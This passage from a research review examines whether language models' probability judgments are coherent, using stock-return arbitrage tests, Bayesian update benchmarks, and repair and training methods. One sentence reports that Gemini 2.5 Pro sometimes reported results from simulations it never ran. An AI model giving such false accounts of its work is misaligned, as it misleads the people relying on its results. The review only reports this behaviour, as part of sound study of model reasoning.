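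All the frontier models in the sample, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, did worse than GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. Only four of the 105 comparisons between models were statistically unclear, so sampling error could explain at most a few of these differences. Andrews and Sarkar had already chosen GPT-OSS-120B for their detailed experiments, after trials on other data suggested that it was unusually coherent, so it did not come first merely because they picked out the winner afterward.

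This result contradicts the simplest form of the prediction, in which the most capable systems are also the most coherent. It is weaker evidence about how coherent these models could be with more reasoning effort, because each one used its provider's default reasoning setting. Andrews and Sarkar also didn't test whether different instructions would change the ranking. Of the 365,100 answers they collected, 345,500 came from GPT-OSS-120B and only 19,600 from the other 14 models combined.

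The Brier scores are close together mainly because daily stock returns are hard to predict. If returns followed a bell curve, a forecaster who knew only that curve would expect an average Brier score of about 0.205 on these 14 questions, which is near the middle of the models' range. Incoherence also affects the Brier score less than it affects a trader's profit. When the arbitrage profit is ε, becoming coherent can guarantee an improvement of at most ε² in the average score, or 0.000004 for a profit of 0.002. For a profit of 0.199, the guaranteed improvement is between 0.003 and 0.04, which is substantial when only 0.019 separates the best model from the worst.

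Models with more coherent answers were also more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Incoherence itself may explain some of this correlation among the least coherent models. It can't explain much among the more coherent ones, since even a profit of 0.02 corresponds to a guaranteed improvement in accuracy of no more than 0.0004. More likely, the same skill helps with both. A model that correctly works out how often past returns fell in each range will give probabilities that are fairly accurate and also add up. Some of the newer models may also have seen the actual returns in their training data, which could have improved their Brier scores. A model that had memorized every outcome would be perfectly coherent too.

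### Linked events

The 14 events in the main test all concern one stock on one day. In another experiment, Andrews and Sarkar showed GPT-OSS-120B the returns of two stocks and asked about each stock separately, then about combinations such as both falling sharply on the same day. Adding the 16 combinations raised the average arbitrage profit by 0.0024, which is more than the total profit in the main test.

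Some increase was likely because there were more questions, and adding a question can never reduce the arbitrage profit, since the trader can ignore the new ticket. Andrews and Sarkar therefore compared sets of eight questions that differed only in how closely the questions were related. Each set contained the four ranges for stock A and four combinations of a range for stock A with a range for stock B. In the linked sets, the combinations divided up a single range of stock A. For example, the probability that stock A falls by more than one standard deviation must equal the sum of the probabilities that it does so while stock B lands in each of its four ranges. In the other sets, each combination used a different range of stock A, so no such sum applied. The average profit was 0.0010 higher in the linked sets, and 0.0021 higher in a similar comparison of one stock over two days.

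Profits also rose when questions linked returns on different days. Comparisons between longer and shorter periods are harder to interpret, because mentioning more days in the instructions changed the model's answers even about the first day. Its next-day forecasts were more coherent when the instructions mentioned three days instead of two.

These results matter for the prediction about capable AI because real beliefs are connected in far more ways than 14 ranges of a stock price are. A trader who can make only a low profit from a short list could make at least that much from a longer list that includes it, and possibly more.

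### The effect of how one asks

Andrews and Sarkar next asked GPT-OSS-120B about the same 14 events in different ways. The table summarizes how they varied the information in the question and the grouping of the questions.

| Change | Effect on arbitrage profit |
|---|---|
| State how often past returns fell in each range | Lower |
| Tell the model to count those frequencies itself | Much higher |
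| Name the company | Slightly higher |
| Name the company and add a news headline | Much higher |
| Ask about an event and its complement together | Lower |
| Ask about two less closely related events together | Higher |
| Ask about all 14 events together | Almost zero |

More information didn't reliably help. A relevant headline might well improve a forecast, but the model may weigh it differently in each session. Counts could also vary between sessions, since a mistake in one need not recur in the next. When Andrews and Sarkar supplied the frequencies, all the sessions started from the same numbers.

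Irrelevant remarks in a prompt could make the models' probabilities much less coherent. Andrews and Sarkar added one of seven short notes from the person requesting the forecast. Most of the notes significantly increased incoherence, including one about having had coffee that morning and one about a phone battery at 70%. The largest increases came from a note expressing optimism and a note from someone with no forecasting knowledge whose "gut says the probability is around 70%". Irrelevant details could raise the profit tenfold.

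A stray number could make a model's probabilities incoherent. Suppose the remark about 70% moves every answer a tenth of the way toward 0.7. An answer of 0.3 for an event becomes 0.34, while the answer of 0.7 for its complement stays the same, so the two add up to 1.04. A person might reasonably treat someone's optimism about a stock as evidence, but then she should raise her probability of a gain and lower her probability of a loss by the same amount.

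Random variation explains little of the incoherence between answers to different questions. Averaging the answers from five runs can't increase the arbitrage profit, and here it reduced the profit modestly. Since 95% of the answers were identical in all five runs, there was little variation to average out. Goldstein's picture of a model drawing its answers from several competing hypotheses therefore doesn't seem to describe GPT-OSS-120B in this task.

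Asking all 14 questions in one session removed almost all the incoherence, leaving about as much as rounding would produce. The model can evidently make its probabilities agree when given the questions together, which suggests that its answers in separate sessions are incoherent because it doesn't take related events into account. This is little help to most users, who ask one question at a time and don't see the answers other people get.

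Andrews and Sarkar also asked for forecasts of a stock's return on a single day two, five and ten years ahead, provided the stock was still trading. The average profits were between 0.007 and 0.008. Nobody can score these forecasts for accuracy yet, but we already know they are incoherent.

### Answers that pass the test

An arbitrage profit beyond rounding error proves that a set of answers is incoherent, but a profit of zero is weaker evidence of good judgment. As Andrews and Sarkar point out, a forecaster who is certain of one precise outcome will pass any such test. Consider a model that is always certain that the next day's return will be between 0 and 1 standard deviations. It gives each of the 14 events a probability of 0 or 1, and its answers are perfectly coherent. If returns followed a bell curve, its average Brier score would be about 0.38, which is far worse than the least accurate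 sampled model's score and worse than the 0.25 it would get by answering 0.5 every time.

Less extreme overconfidence can hide incoherence too. *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, by Matta, Naphade and Zou, introduced CoherenceBench, which tests whether a model's confidence in its answers obeys the laws of probability. A companion paper by the same team, *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026), describes experiments with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model. One test used questions that require two steps, such as finding out who directed a film and then where that person was born. The model's confidence in its answer to the whole question should equal its confidence in the first step multiplied by its confidence in the second, given the first. The confidence it stated in words differed from that product by only 0.06 on average, but this was because it stated nearly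 100% almost every time, and multiplying two numbers close to 1 gives another number close to 1.

In a different test, Matta and colleagues asked the model the same factual question 16 times. After each answer, they asked how likely it was to be right, in a separate conversation that showed the model only that answer. Its confidences in the different answers should have added up to 1, but they missed that total by 5.06 on average because the model was almost certain of several incompatible answers.

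The headline figure from this work is that models are less confident on logically easier questions 31% of the time. Confidence here is measured differently, as the share of 16 sampled answers that agree with one another. The 31% is the rate at which the Qwen model was more confident about a whole two-step question than about its second step alone, even though it had been given the correct answer to the first step. Among five other models, the rate ranged from 14% to 40%. Matta and colleagues count each such case as a violation of monotonicity, reasoning that anyone who can answer the whole question can answer its second step.

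That doesn't follow if the model is wrong about the first step. For example, it might mistakenly believe that Alfred Hitchcock directed some obscure film. It may then confidently answer "London" when asked where the film's director was born, but have no idea where the real director was born when given that person's name. This drop in confidence doesn't violate the laws of probability, because the two answers are about different people. Some of the 31% may reflect false beliefs instead of incoherent ones. The model also answered at a temperature of 0.5, which distorts the frequencies of its answers.

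Audits of single models can also miss conflicts within larger systems. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) studies agents that combine probabilities from several components, each of which sees only part of a problem. Suppose one component gives a probability of 0.3 that a port will close, and another gives 0.4 that the port will close and a shipment will be late. Neither component has contradicted itself, but the two numbers are incoherent together. Kotawala measures the distance from the combined answers to the nearest coherent set. In this example, the nearest coherent answers are 0.35 for both, and moving to them improves the Brier score by at least 0.005 whatever happens. A system can calculate this distance while running, provided its designers have specified how the components' questions are related.

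## Does coherence improve with capability and reasoning?

If optimization for capability removes incoherence, more capable models should be more coherent. Researchers have compared larger models with smaller ones, newer models with older ones, and the same model with and without reasoning or tools. Differences between large and small models reflect what training did to the networks, whereas turning on reasoning lets the same network write out intermediate steps before it answers. A gain from reasoning therefore shows that a model can work out coherent answers, but not that it already had coherent credences.

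Many of these studies test whether answers obey Bayes' theorem, which follows from the laws of probability. The probability that A and B are both true equals the probability of A times the probability of B given A. It also equals the probability of B times the probability of A given B, so coherent answers must make the two products equal. It follows that evidence should multiply the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the evidence's probabilities under each. If a symptom is four times as common with flu as with a cold, seeing it should change the odds of flu versus a cold from 1:2 to 2:1.

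### Larger models

The clearest evidence that coherence grows with size comes from *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025), which tested five families of models that had only been pretrained. GPT-4o wrote the test material in ten categories, such as novelists. For each model, the researchers recorded the probability of "Jane Austen" after "My favourite author is", with and without an earlier sentence about liking social observers. They also recorded the probability of that sentence after text naming Austen as the favorite. They repeated these measurements for Shakespeare and other authors, each in a separate context.

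These numbers determine how far the sentence should have shifted the odds between two novelists and how far it did. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the required and actual shifts, both measured in log odds, over 6,460 cases. The table also gives the slope, which is the average actual shift per unit of required shift. The slope would be 1 if the model followed Bayes' theorem exactly.

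| Family | Parameters of the smaller and larger model | Coefficient | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 and 1.6 billion | 0.48 and 0.60 | 0.35 and 0.33 |
| Pythia | 0.21 and 12 billion | 0.51 and 0.68 | 0.34 and 0.40 |
| Falcon 3 | 1.7 and 10 billion | 0.59 and 0.69 | 0.30 and 0.35 |
| Llama 3 | 1.2 and 8 billion | 0.66 and 0.74 | 0.38 and 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.1 and 15 billion | 0.67 and 0.74 | 0.39 and 0.48 |

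Across all the models tested, the coefficient had a correlation of 0.906 with the logarithm of model size. It also rose significantly with scores on four of six standard benchmarks. All the models updated too little. A model with a slope of 0.46 multiplies the odds by only about 1.9 when the evidence should multiply them by 4.

Correlation is an odd measure of coherence because it ignores this shortfall. A model that always shifted the log odds by half the right amount would have a perfect coefficient of 1, yet its answers would be incoherent whenever the evidence mattered. Imran and colleagues considered using the average squared error instead, but rejected it because a model that gives every piece of text the same probability would have an error of zero. Such a model is in fact coherent on this test, just as a forecaster who always says 50% is coherent about A and not-A. The coefficient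 mixes coherence with informativeness, and it can rise because the required shifts get larger while the errors stay the same size.

It is also unclear whether these are credences in the relevant sense. The test amounts to checking whether the odds between two novelists stay the same when the two sentences swap places. Softmax and the chain rule don't guarantee this, since the two orders are different texts. But a perfect predictor of text would pass only if people wrote the sentences in both orders with the same relative frequencies. So the improvement with size, though real, may reflect better modeling of text. The models were also small by current standards, and none had been through post-training.

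Following one network as it trains would be a better test of the prediction about training. Imran and colleagues did this with four Pythia models saved at different stages. The coefficient tended to rise with further training, but the trend was not statistically significant.

Results for post-trained models are less encouraging. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. In one task, a model saw 50 movie ratings from an unknown user, along with the average ratings given by four types of user. It had to say which type the user was and predict the user's rating of another movie. The table shows how far the models' probabilities were from the correct Bayesian ones, from 0 (a perfect match) to 100 (the greatest possible distance).

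| Model | Distance for the type of user | Distance for the next rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 3 billion | 61 | 28 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 45 | 53 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 61 | 37 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 47 | 66 |

The larger models were better at working out the type of user but worse at predicting the rating that depends on it. Some gap between the models' predictions and the correct answer was unavoidable, because the correct answer used the full distribution of ratings for each type and the models saw only averages. That doesn't explain why the gap grew with model size, but overconfidence may. When the same models saw a series of coin flips, the smaller ones' estimates often stayed too close to 50%, while the larger ones' often went too far toward 0 or 100%. A vague rating forecast can end up near the correct one when the correct one is spread out.

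This task measures agreement with a correct answer, which is a stricter standard than coherence. Still, a model that has information about what kind of person a user is and how such people rate movies has what it needs for the prediction. Larger models had more of this information but didn't reliably combine it.

Size may also help models follow one law of probability but not another. In *OptimismBench* (2026), Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 rated a conjunction as more probable than one of its parts in 5% of cases, and the larger Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 never did. But when a "dose" increased, the three models' judgments moved in the wrong direction in 29%, 33% and 29% of cases. These reversals are incoherent only if one event entails the other, so some may be mistakes about the world. The conjunction fallacy is famous, and larger models may have learned to avoid it specifically.

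### Newer models

Comparisons by date are harder to interpret, because developers change many things between releases. In the Bayesian coefficient study, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, released in 2024, did almost as well as a 2023 Pythia model four times its size. But the 10-billion-parameter Falcon 3, also from 2024, did hardly better than that Pythia model. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr had earlier found no gain in Bayesian consistency from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, although GPT-4 did better on their other checks. Imran and colleagues suspect that the error measure in that test penalized GPT-4 for being more confident. In the stock-return audit, GPT-OSS-120B did better than newer frontier models.

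Potash, the most recent comparison, tests models on the law of total probability, which says that an event's probability is the average of its probabilities under each possible hidden cause, weighted by how likely each cause is. In one item, several news sources with different track records report on whether a textile plant will close. One of them, a gazette, may be careful or careless. The correct probability that it is careful is 0.258. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if the gazette is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall probability is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374, or 0.307. Each model had to give each of these probabilities in a separate session, with the same records every time.

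Potash measured in log-odds the gap between the direct answer and the one computed from the components. The log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). On this scale, going from 1% to 2% is about as large a change as going from 33% to 50%. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

A gap may come from unstable answers or from a persistent inconsistency. Suppose three wordings give gaps of 0.4, −0.3 and −0.1. These average zero, so the model's answers vary, but the gap has no consistent direction. If the gaps are 0.35, 0.25 and 0.3, the inconsistency persists across wordings. Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings and estimated the typical size of the persistent part of the gap.

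| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap (95% interval) | Rewording noise | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) | 0.16 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) | 0.34 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) | 0.30 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00–0.32) | 0.51 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) | 0.50 | 4,400 |
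| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) | 0.53 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) | 0.64 | 1,100 |

The persistent gap can exceed the average gap because it gives extra weight to large conflicts and covers somewhat different items. DeepSeek, for example, was almost exactly coherent on most items and far off on a few. Gemini and GLM had the same average gap, but asking several times and averaging the answers would reduce GLM's gap much more than Gemini's.

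GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were very coherent. Their direct answers differed from the computed ones by an average of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points, and the difference between the two models was not significant. Both were significantly more coherent than Gemini, GLM and Haiku. The gap between Opus and Haiku is the clearest evidence for the prediction, because both come from the same developer and generation, and Haiku is the small, fast model. There were only seven models from six developers, so the rest of the ranking could reflect differences in training rather than capability.

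More coherent models also tended to be more accurate, as in Andrews and Sarkar's sample. Within each model, answers with gaps above 0.5 had errors two to five times as large as those with gaps below 0.1. For every model, the computed answer was closer to the truth than the direct answer less than half the time, so replacing the direct answer with the computed one would not generally have helped. Haiku's direct answers tended to be higher than its computed ones, while Gemini's tended to be lower, so no single correction would make all the models coherent.

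A small gap on this test doesn't establish coherence in general. Suppose two hidden causes are equally likely, and an event has a probability of 0.2 under one and 0.6 under the other, so 0.4 overall. If a model pulls every answer a fifth of the way toward 0.5, it answers 0.26, 0.58 and 0.42. The average of 0.26 and 0.58 is exactly 0.42, so the gap is zero. The test could therefore miss the kind of distortion that Zhu and Griffiths found in older models.

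### Reasoning and tools

Longer reasoning was not associated with greater coherence in Potash's data. The two most coherent models wrote the least before answering, and DeepSeek wrote about forty times as much as GPT-6.1 Sol. The models differ in many other ways, so Potash also compared each model's answers to different wordings of the same question. Answers to wordings that prompted more reasoning were neither more nor less coherent, with correlations from −0.08 to 0.13.

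*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) reports that models become more incoherent the longer they reason, but it uses "incoherent" in a different sense. Hägele, Gema and colleagues split a model's error into bias, the error of its average answer, and variance, the scatter of its answers around that average over repeated attempts. They call the share due to variance "error-incoherence". A model that always gave 0.9 to A and 0.9 to not-A would have zero error-incoherence, because its answers never vary, even though its credences are badly incoherent. A model that gave a different coherent pair of credences on each attempt would have some error-incoherence.

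These results concern reliability, and are closer to the noise Potash describes from rewording than to the persistent gap. When Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini reasoned for longer than usual on a question, variance made up a larger share of their error. In larger Qwen3 models, that share was lower on easy questions but the same or higher on the hardest ones. The results don't show whether a model's credences in related propositions are consistent with each other.

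Whether a model reasons at all makes a large difference. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal built ProteinWorld, an artificial science with invented protein classes and experiments. The prompt gives a model the starting probability of each of eight classes, all the probabilities linking classes to experimental results, and the results so far. The model must then state the updated probability of each class. In a second task, the model plays Twenty Questions to identify an animal. The paper compares its updates with the model's own estimates of how likely each answer would be for each animal, so this task tests whether the updates agree with the model's other probabilities.

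Without reasoning, all five models tested on these tasks moved far from the Bayesian answer within a few experiments. By the end, they gave the right hypothesis at least 30 percentage points less probability than an exact Bayesian reasoner did. Newer models did somewhat better than older ones. In ProteinWorld, they often identified the most likely class but gave it too much or too little probability. The weakest model did no better than guessing.

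With reasoning turned on, three of the newer models came close to the exact answer in the simple version of ProteinWorld, however many experiments they had seen. Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, identified proteins as well as the exact reasoner, and its updates in Twenty Questions were mostly consistent for up to ten questions. The models set up Bayes' theorem correctly, and their remaining errors in ProteinWorld were numerical slips. They often kept checking a correct answer for thousands of tokens. This redundant checking may explain why longer reasoning didn't help in Potash's study, where all seven models reasoned to some extent.

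A harder version of ProteinWorld has no exact formula and requires simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized this without a hint, but when it couldn't run code, it sometimes reported results from simulations it had never run. Once it could run Python, its answers came close to the Bayesian ones and its success matched the exact reasoner's.

A model that calculates better won't necessarily have better beliefs. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) measured how far several ways for models to update on evidence departed from Bayes' theorem. Some were nearly Bayesian, and others followed a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often did better on the task than exact Bayesian updating, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the models' probabilistic pictures of the world are wrong.

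Making a model's answers consistent with each other can make one of them less accurate. Suppose that a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease, and that a model estimates that a symptom occurs in 90% of patients with the disease and 10% of those without it. By Bayes' theorem, these estimates imply that a patient with the symptom has a 90% chance of having the disease. But if the true rates are 60% and 30%, the right answer is 67%. If the model answers 70% when asked directly, its answer is inconsistent with its own estimates but nearly correct, and changing it to 90% would make it worse. This doesn't conflict with the dominance theorem, which doesn't imply that recalculating one answer from mistaken others will improve it.

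### Calculation, shared context or settled credences

The improvement in coherence with capability and reasoning could have at least three sources. More capable models may be better at arithmetic. They may make better use of earlier answers in their context. Or they may have a single underlying set of credences that they consult whenever someone asks. Only the last explanation would fully support the prediction that capable systems will hold coherent credences.

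Models answer more coherently when they can see their earlier answers. Filbry, Melo and Gal asked three models about future events, such as the critics' rating of an unreleased film, in 30 scenarios that tested extensionality, monotonicity and normalization. When the questions came in separate conversations, more than half the sets of answers violated the law being tested, for almost every combination of model and law. When all the questions came in one dialogue, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma-4-31B. It also fell markedly for Qwen-2.5-32B, an older model without a reasoning mode. Filbry, Melo and Gal conclude that the models can apply the laws but lack a persistent representation shared across conversations.

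These percentages count the sets of answers that were open to a Dutch book, however small the conflict. For example, a model that gave 70% to an event and 31% to its negation would violate normalization. So the violation rate could exceed 50% even if the gaps were as small as those Potash found in the best models.

The best models in Potash's tests were nearly coherent across separate sessions, where they couldn't see their earlier answers. This is better evidence for a stable set of credences, but correct arithmetic can explain much of this coherence. On artificial items that stated every probability, excluding multi-step claims, no model's average gap was above 0.055. A model that calculates each answer correctly will be coherent without remembering or comparing its answers. The largest gaps occurred on claims with several linked parts and only verbal evidence, such as a source that is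 "almost always correct". Haiku's average gap on these claims was 0.80, about the difference between 50% and 69%, while GPT-6.1 Sol's was 0.16 and Opus 5.5's was 0.23.

Those last two figures are hard to explain by arithmetic alone, because the models had to turn words into numbers and did so in much the same way each time. But every session contained the same records, which partly served to keep the answers consistent, as earlier answers do in a dialogue. The forecasting questions came with no shared records, so a model had to draw on whatever background knowledge each wording brought up. Andrews and Sarkar's stock forecasts also fit this explanation, because stating the past frequencies in every prompt made the answers more coherent.

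For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether a system stores its credences or recalculates them. A pocket calculator contains no table of products, yet its answers agree with one another. If a model can reach the same well-founded answer from any starting point, an analyst can treat it as coherent. The distinction matters when there is no agreed calculation, as with the chance that a war will start or a new drug will succeed. Separate sessions may then begin from different considerations, and skill at arithmetic won't make their answers agree.

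## Can models be trained to be coherent, and does accuracy follow?

Developers can correct a model's incoherent probabilities after it answers or train it to give coherent ones. Neither would be necessary if ordinary optimization already made models coherent, so these efforts also test the prediction that capable systems will be coherent.

### Repairing answers after the fact

Paleka and colleagues built ArbitrageForecaster, which applies their consistency checks to its own answers. It takes a question, generates a logically related one, such as its negation, and gets probabilities for both from an ordinary model. It then finds the coherent probabilities that would earn a trader the largest guaranteed profit against the model's answers, and returns the one for the original question. These probabilities are the projection under the logarithmic score, so if the model gives 0.9 to A and 0.2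 to not-A, the repaired answer for A is about 0.86.

The repaired forecaster can still be incoherent. Suppose the model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase, and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. ArbitrageForecaster compares each question with the next, so it answers about 0.55 to the original and 0.65 to the paraphrase. Repeating the repair can help, but with pairs of questions each extra round doubles the number of forecasts needed, so four rounds take 16 forecasts to produce one answer.

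In tests with GPT-4o-mini, the repairs made forecasts more consistent on the relations they targeted, and further rounds increased consistency further. The gain was largest for negation and smallest for the expected-evidence check. But the repaired forecaster was not reliably more consistent on other checks or more accurate on resolved questions.

This doesn't contradict the dominance theorem, which covers the total penalty for all the related questions, whereas the user sees only one answer. In an example from *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026), a model puts the chance that a candidate wins by at least 1% of the vote at 0.40, and the chance of a win by at least 5% at 0.50. These are incoherent, since every 5% win is also a 1% win, and the projection changes both to 0.45. If the true probabilities are 0.40 and 0.30, the first forecast was exactly right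 and the projection makes it less accurate. The pair still improves, because the sum of the squared distances from the true probabilities falls from 0.04 to 0.025.

The same thing can happen on average over many questions. Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 a search tool and asked it 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark, along with their negations. Its average Brier score was 0.152 on the original questions and 0.176 on the negations, although a coherent forecaster would score the same on both. Replacing each pair of answers with its projection would lower the combined penalty from 0.328 to about 0.305. But each wording would then score about 0.152, so the score on the original questions would not improve. Projecting larger groups of about seven related questions improved that score by 2.8%.

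A repair can also improve the Brier score while reducing the number of right answers. Suppose a model gives a true claim a credence of 0.55 in one format and 0.30 in another. Averaging them to 0.425 lowers the total Brier penalty from 0.69 to 0.66, but the model now leans toward the wrong answer in both formats instead of one. A similar effect may explain a result in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*. Projecting a small model's answers about facts lowered the share of right answers from 50.0% to 46.8% when the projection reconciled two versions of the same question, but raised it from 52.7% to 61.2% when the projection reconciled claims with their negations.

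### A model that reconciles forecasts

Projection gives every forecast equal weight, even if one rests on good evidence and another on a misunderstanding. Yuan and colleagues therefore trained a second model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to read a group of related questions, along with GPT-5.1's forecast and reasoning for each, and produce new probabilities. They left GPT-5.1 unchanged. The training loss gave about equal weight to the Brier score on the original questions, a penalty for inconsistency, and the distance from GPT-5.1's forecasts.

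The table shows the changes relative to GPT-5.1's own forecasts. A sum violation occurs when the probabilities of exclusive and exhaustive outcomes don't add up to 1. An order violation occurs when an event gets a lower probability than another event that entails it.

| Method | Brier score | Sum violations | Order violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Average of ten forecasts per question | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
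| Trained reconciler | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Reconciler trained without the inconsistency penalty | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Reconciler without GPT-5.1's reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Reconciler without the related questions | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |

The reconciler improved both accuracy and coherence, but mostly for different reasons. Removing the inconsistency penalty did not significantly change accuracy, and neither did replacing the related questions with ten forecasts of the same question. Removing GPT-5.1's reasoning eliminated most of the gain in accuracy but had little effect on coherence. The gain in accuracy seems to come from learning to weigh evidence, and much of the gain in coherence from the penalty.

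The version without the inconsistency penalty tests fairly directly whether training for accuracy produces coherence. It removed about half of the sum violations and over a third of the order violations. Some of that improvement may come from reduced random variation, since averaging ten forecasts did about as well. This version was also given all the related questions together, which makes coherence easier than it would be across separate sessions.

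### Training on a model's own conclusions

An early attempt to make the model itself coherent used an artificial language. Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, trained small networks from scratch on sentences that ranked 200 objects. Fifteen simulated authors wrote the texts for each network. Each author was consistent, but they disagreed with one another. To measure a network's credence, the researchers hid the word that indicated which of two objects ranked higher and recorded the probability the network gave to each possibility.

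After this training, credences in a sentence and its negation added up to 1, but the networks violated other laws, including the rule that the probability of two claims both being true can't depend on their order. Betz and Richardson then had each network write texts based on its strongest beliefs, and trained it on the sentences it generated most confidently. Over 300 rounds, this substantially reduced the violations. A forerunner of the study, *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, found that networks trained this way became more informative as they became more coherent, so their credences were not merely moving toward 0.5.

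One of the 2023 measures required the credence that A ranks below C to be at least the credence that A ranks below B times the credence that B ranks below C. Some networks failed this more than 15% of the time, but coherent credences can fail it too. If the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, each listed from lowest to highest, are equally likely, then A ranks below B with probability 2/3 and B below C with probability 2/3, but A ranks below C with probability 1/3, which is less than the required 4/9. Betz and Richardson acknowledge that the requirement is not a law of probability.

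Self-training also mattered when a network had to learn a fact that contradicted its original texts. If it kept generating texts and training on them, it accepted the new fact and remained about as coherent as before. If it instead trained on the new fact together with a record of its old beliefs, its credences ended up near 0.5 and it became less consistent.

### Training against a bettor

In September 2026, Dragonevskiy reported five experiments in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, most of which trained language models to avoid losing to a bettor. The first measured how much a bettor could win from four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters before this training. Dragonevskiy had decided in advance to abandon the project if the median arbitrage profit was below 0.05 for every model, and the highest median was only 0.024. But the overall medians were low despite large conflicts on particular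 topics. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 was almost perfectly coherent about capital cities, yet the bettor's median profit against it was 0.43 on comparisons of mountains' heights and 0.48 on rivers' lengths. The most a bettor can win on these bets is 0.5, when a model is certain of both a claim and its negation.

The second experiment trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on questions about facts and added a penalty equal to the profit of the best possible bettor, who could bet on a claim and its negation or on the same claim in two formats. For credences x and y in a claim and its negation, the profit is |x + y − 1|/2. On new claims and their negations, the median profit was 0.331 after training on facts alone and 0.003 with the penalty.

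Two of the four runs achieved this by becoming uninformative. On questions that required a chain of inferences, they did no better than guessing. Dragonevskiy found two kinds of collapse. In one, the model gave every claim a credence of 0.5. In the other, its credences were extreme and consistent with each other but had little to do with the truth. The bettor can't profit from either, so the penalty doesn't discourage them. Training on the facts should have discouraged them, but in these runs it was not enough to prevent them.

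The third experiment added a calibration term (a Brier penalty on claims whose truth value is known and on their negations) and reduced the weight of the betting penalty. The first row of the table shows the original model, and the other rows show averages over ten runs. The triples are linked comparisons of three things, such as the heights of three mountains. The bettor never bet on these triples during training.

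| Training | Profit on negations | Profit across formats | Profit on triples | Right answers about new facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.097 | 0.004 | 55% |
| Facts only | 0.282 | 0.116 | 0.020 | 83% |
| Facts, calibration term and bettor | 0.0015 | 0.041 | 0.0015 | 85% |

Eight of the ten runs with the bettor avoided collapse, and one of the other two narrowly missed the required score. Triples improved in all ten runs, so some of the coherence extended to a pattern that was not in the training. The calibration term alone reduced the profit on negations but not across formats, so the improvement across formats came from the bettor.

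Accuracy barely changed. The difference between 83% and 85% is smaller than the variation between runs. On questions requiring a chain of inferences, the models trained with the bettor did slightly worse, at 91% compared with 94%. Coherence therefore came with little or no loss of accuracy here, but no clear gain.

The fourth experiment repeated the training at 7 billion parameters. The profit on negations fell from 0.118 to zero, but one of four runs collapsed to 51% accuracy on facts. In a small follow-up, four runs with either a weaker betting penalty or a stronger calibration term all avoided collapse. At the smaller size, the experiment also replaced the ideal bettor with a network that had to learn which bets were profitable. Given a mix of genuine bets and decoys that paired unrelated claims, the network learned to put 75% of its money on the genuine ones. This matters because ordinary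 text doesn't come with a list of logically related claims.

The fifth experiment repeated the training on a different model, Phi-3.5-mini. Median profit on negations fell almost to zero, and accuracy on facts was 82% with the bettor and 78% without it. The coherence mostly carried over to new wording. On questions that expressed negation with "it is false that", a phrase absent from the training, the profit was 0.005 with the bettor and 0.126 without it.

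### Coherent and badly wrong

The last experiment also showed why the larger Qwen models had looked so coherent before any training against a bettor. Dragonevskiy rated their answers on a scale from 0, for a credence of 0.5, to 1, for complete certainty. The 7-billion-parameter model scored close to 1 on almost every type of question, and even its less confident answers usually scored at least 0.7, which corresponds to a credence of about 0.95 or 0.05. Near-certain answers can pass a negation test even when they are wrong, so part of the reason larger models appeared more coherent was that they were more confident. By contrast, SmolLM3-3B, from a different family, was much more confident about real facts than about fictional ones it could not have learned.

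Suppose a bridge collapse has four possible explanations, exactly one of which is true. A model that assigns probability 1 to one explanation and 0 to the others is coherent. The table compares it with an incoherent model, the incoherent model's projection, and someone who has no idea.

| Credences in the four explanations | Brier penalty if the first is true | Brier penalty if the fourth is true |
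|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1, 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.04 | 2.04 |
| 0.9, 0.1, 0, 0 (projection of the row above) | 0.02 | 1.82 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Projection improves the incoherent model's score whichever explanation is true, but the improved score can still be bad. If the fourth is true, the penalty falls from 2.04 to 1.82, which is more than twice the penalty for admitting complete ignorance. The calculation does not show whether the model has chosen the wrong explanation.

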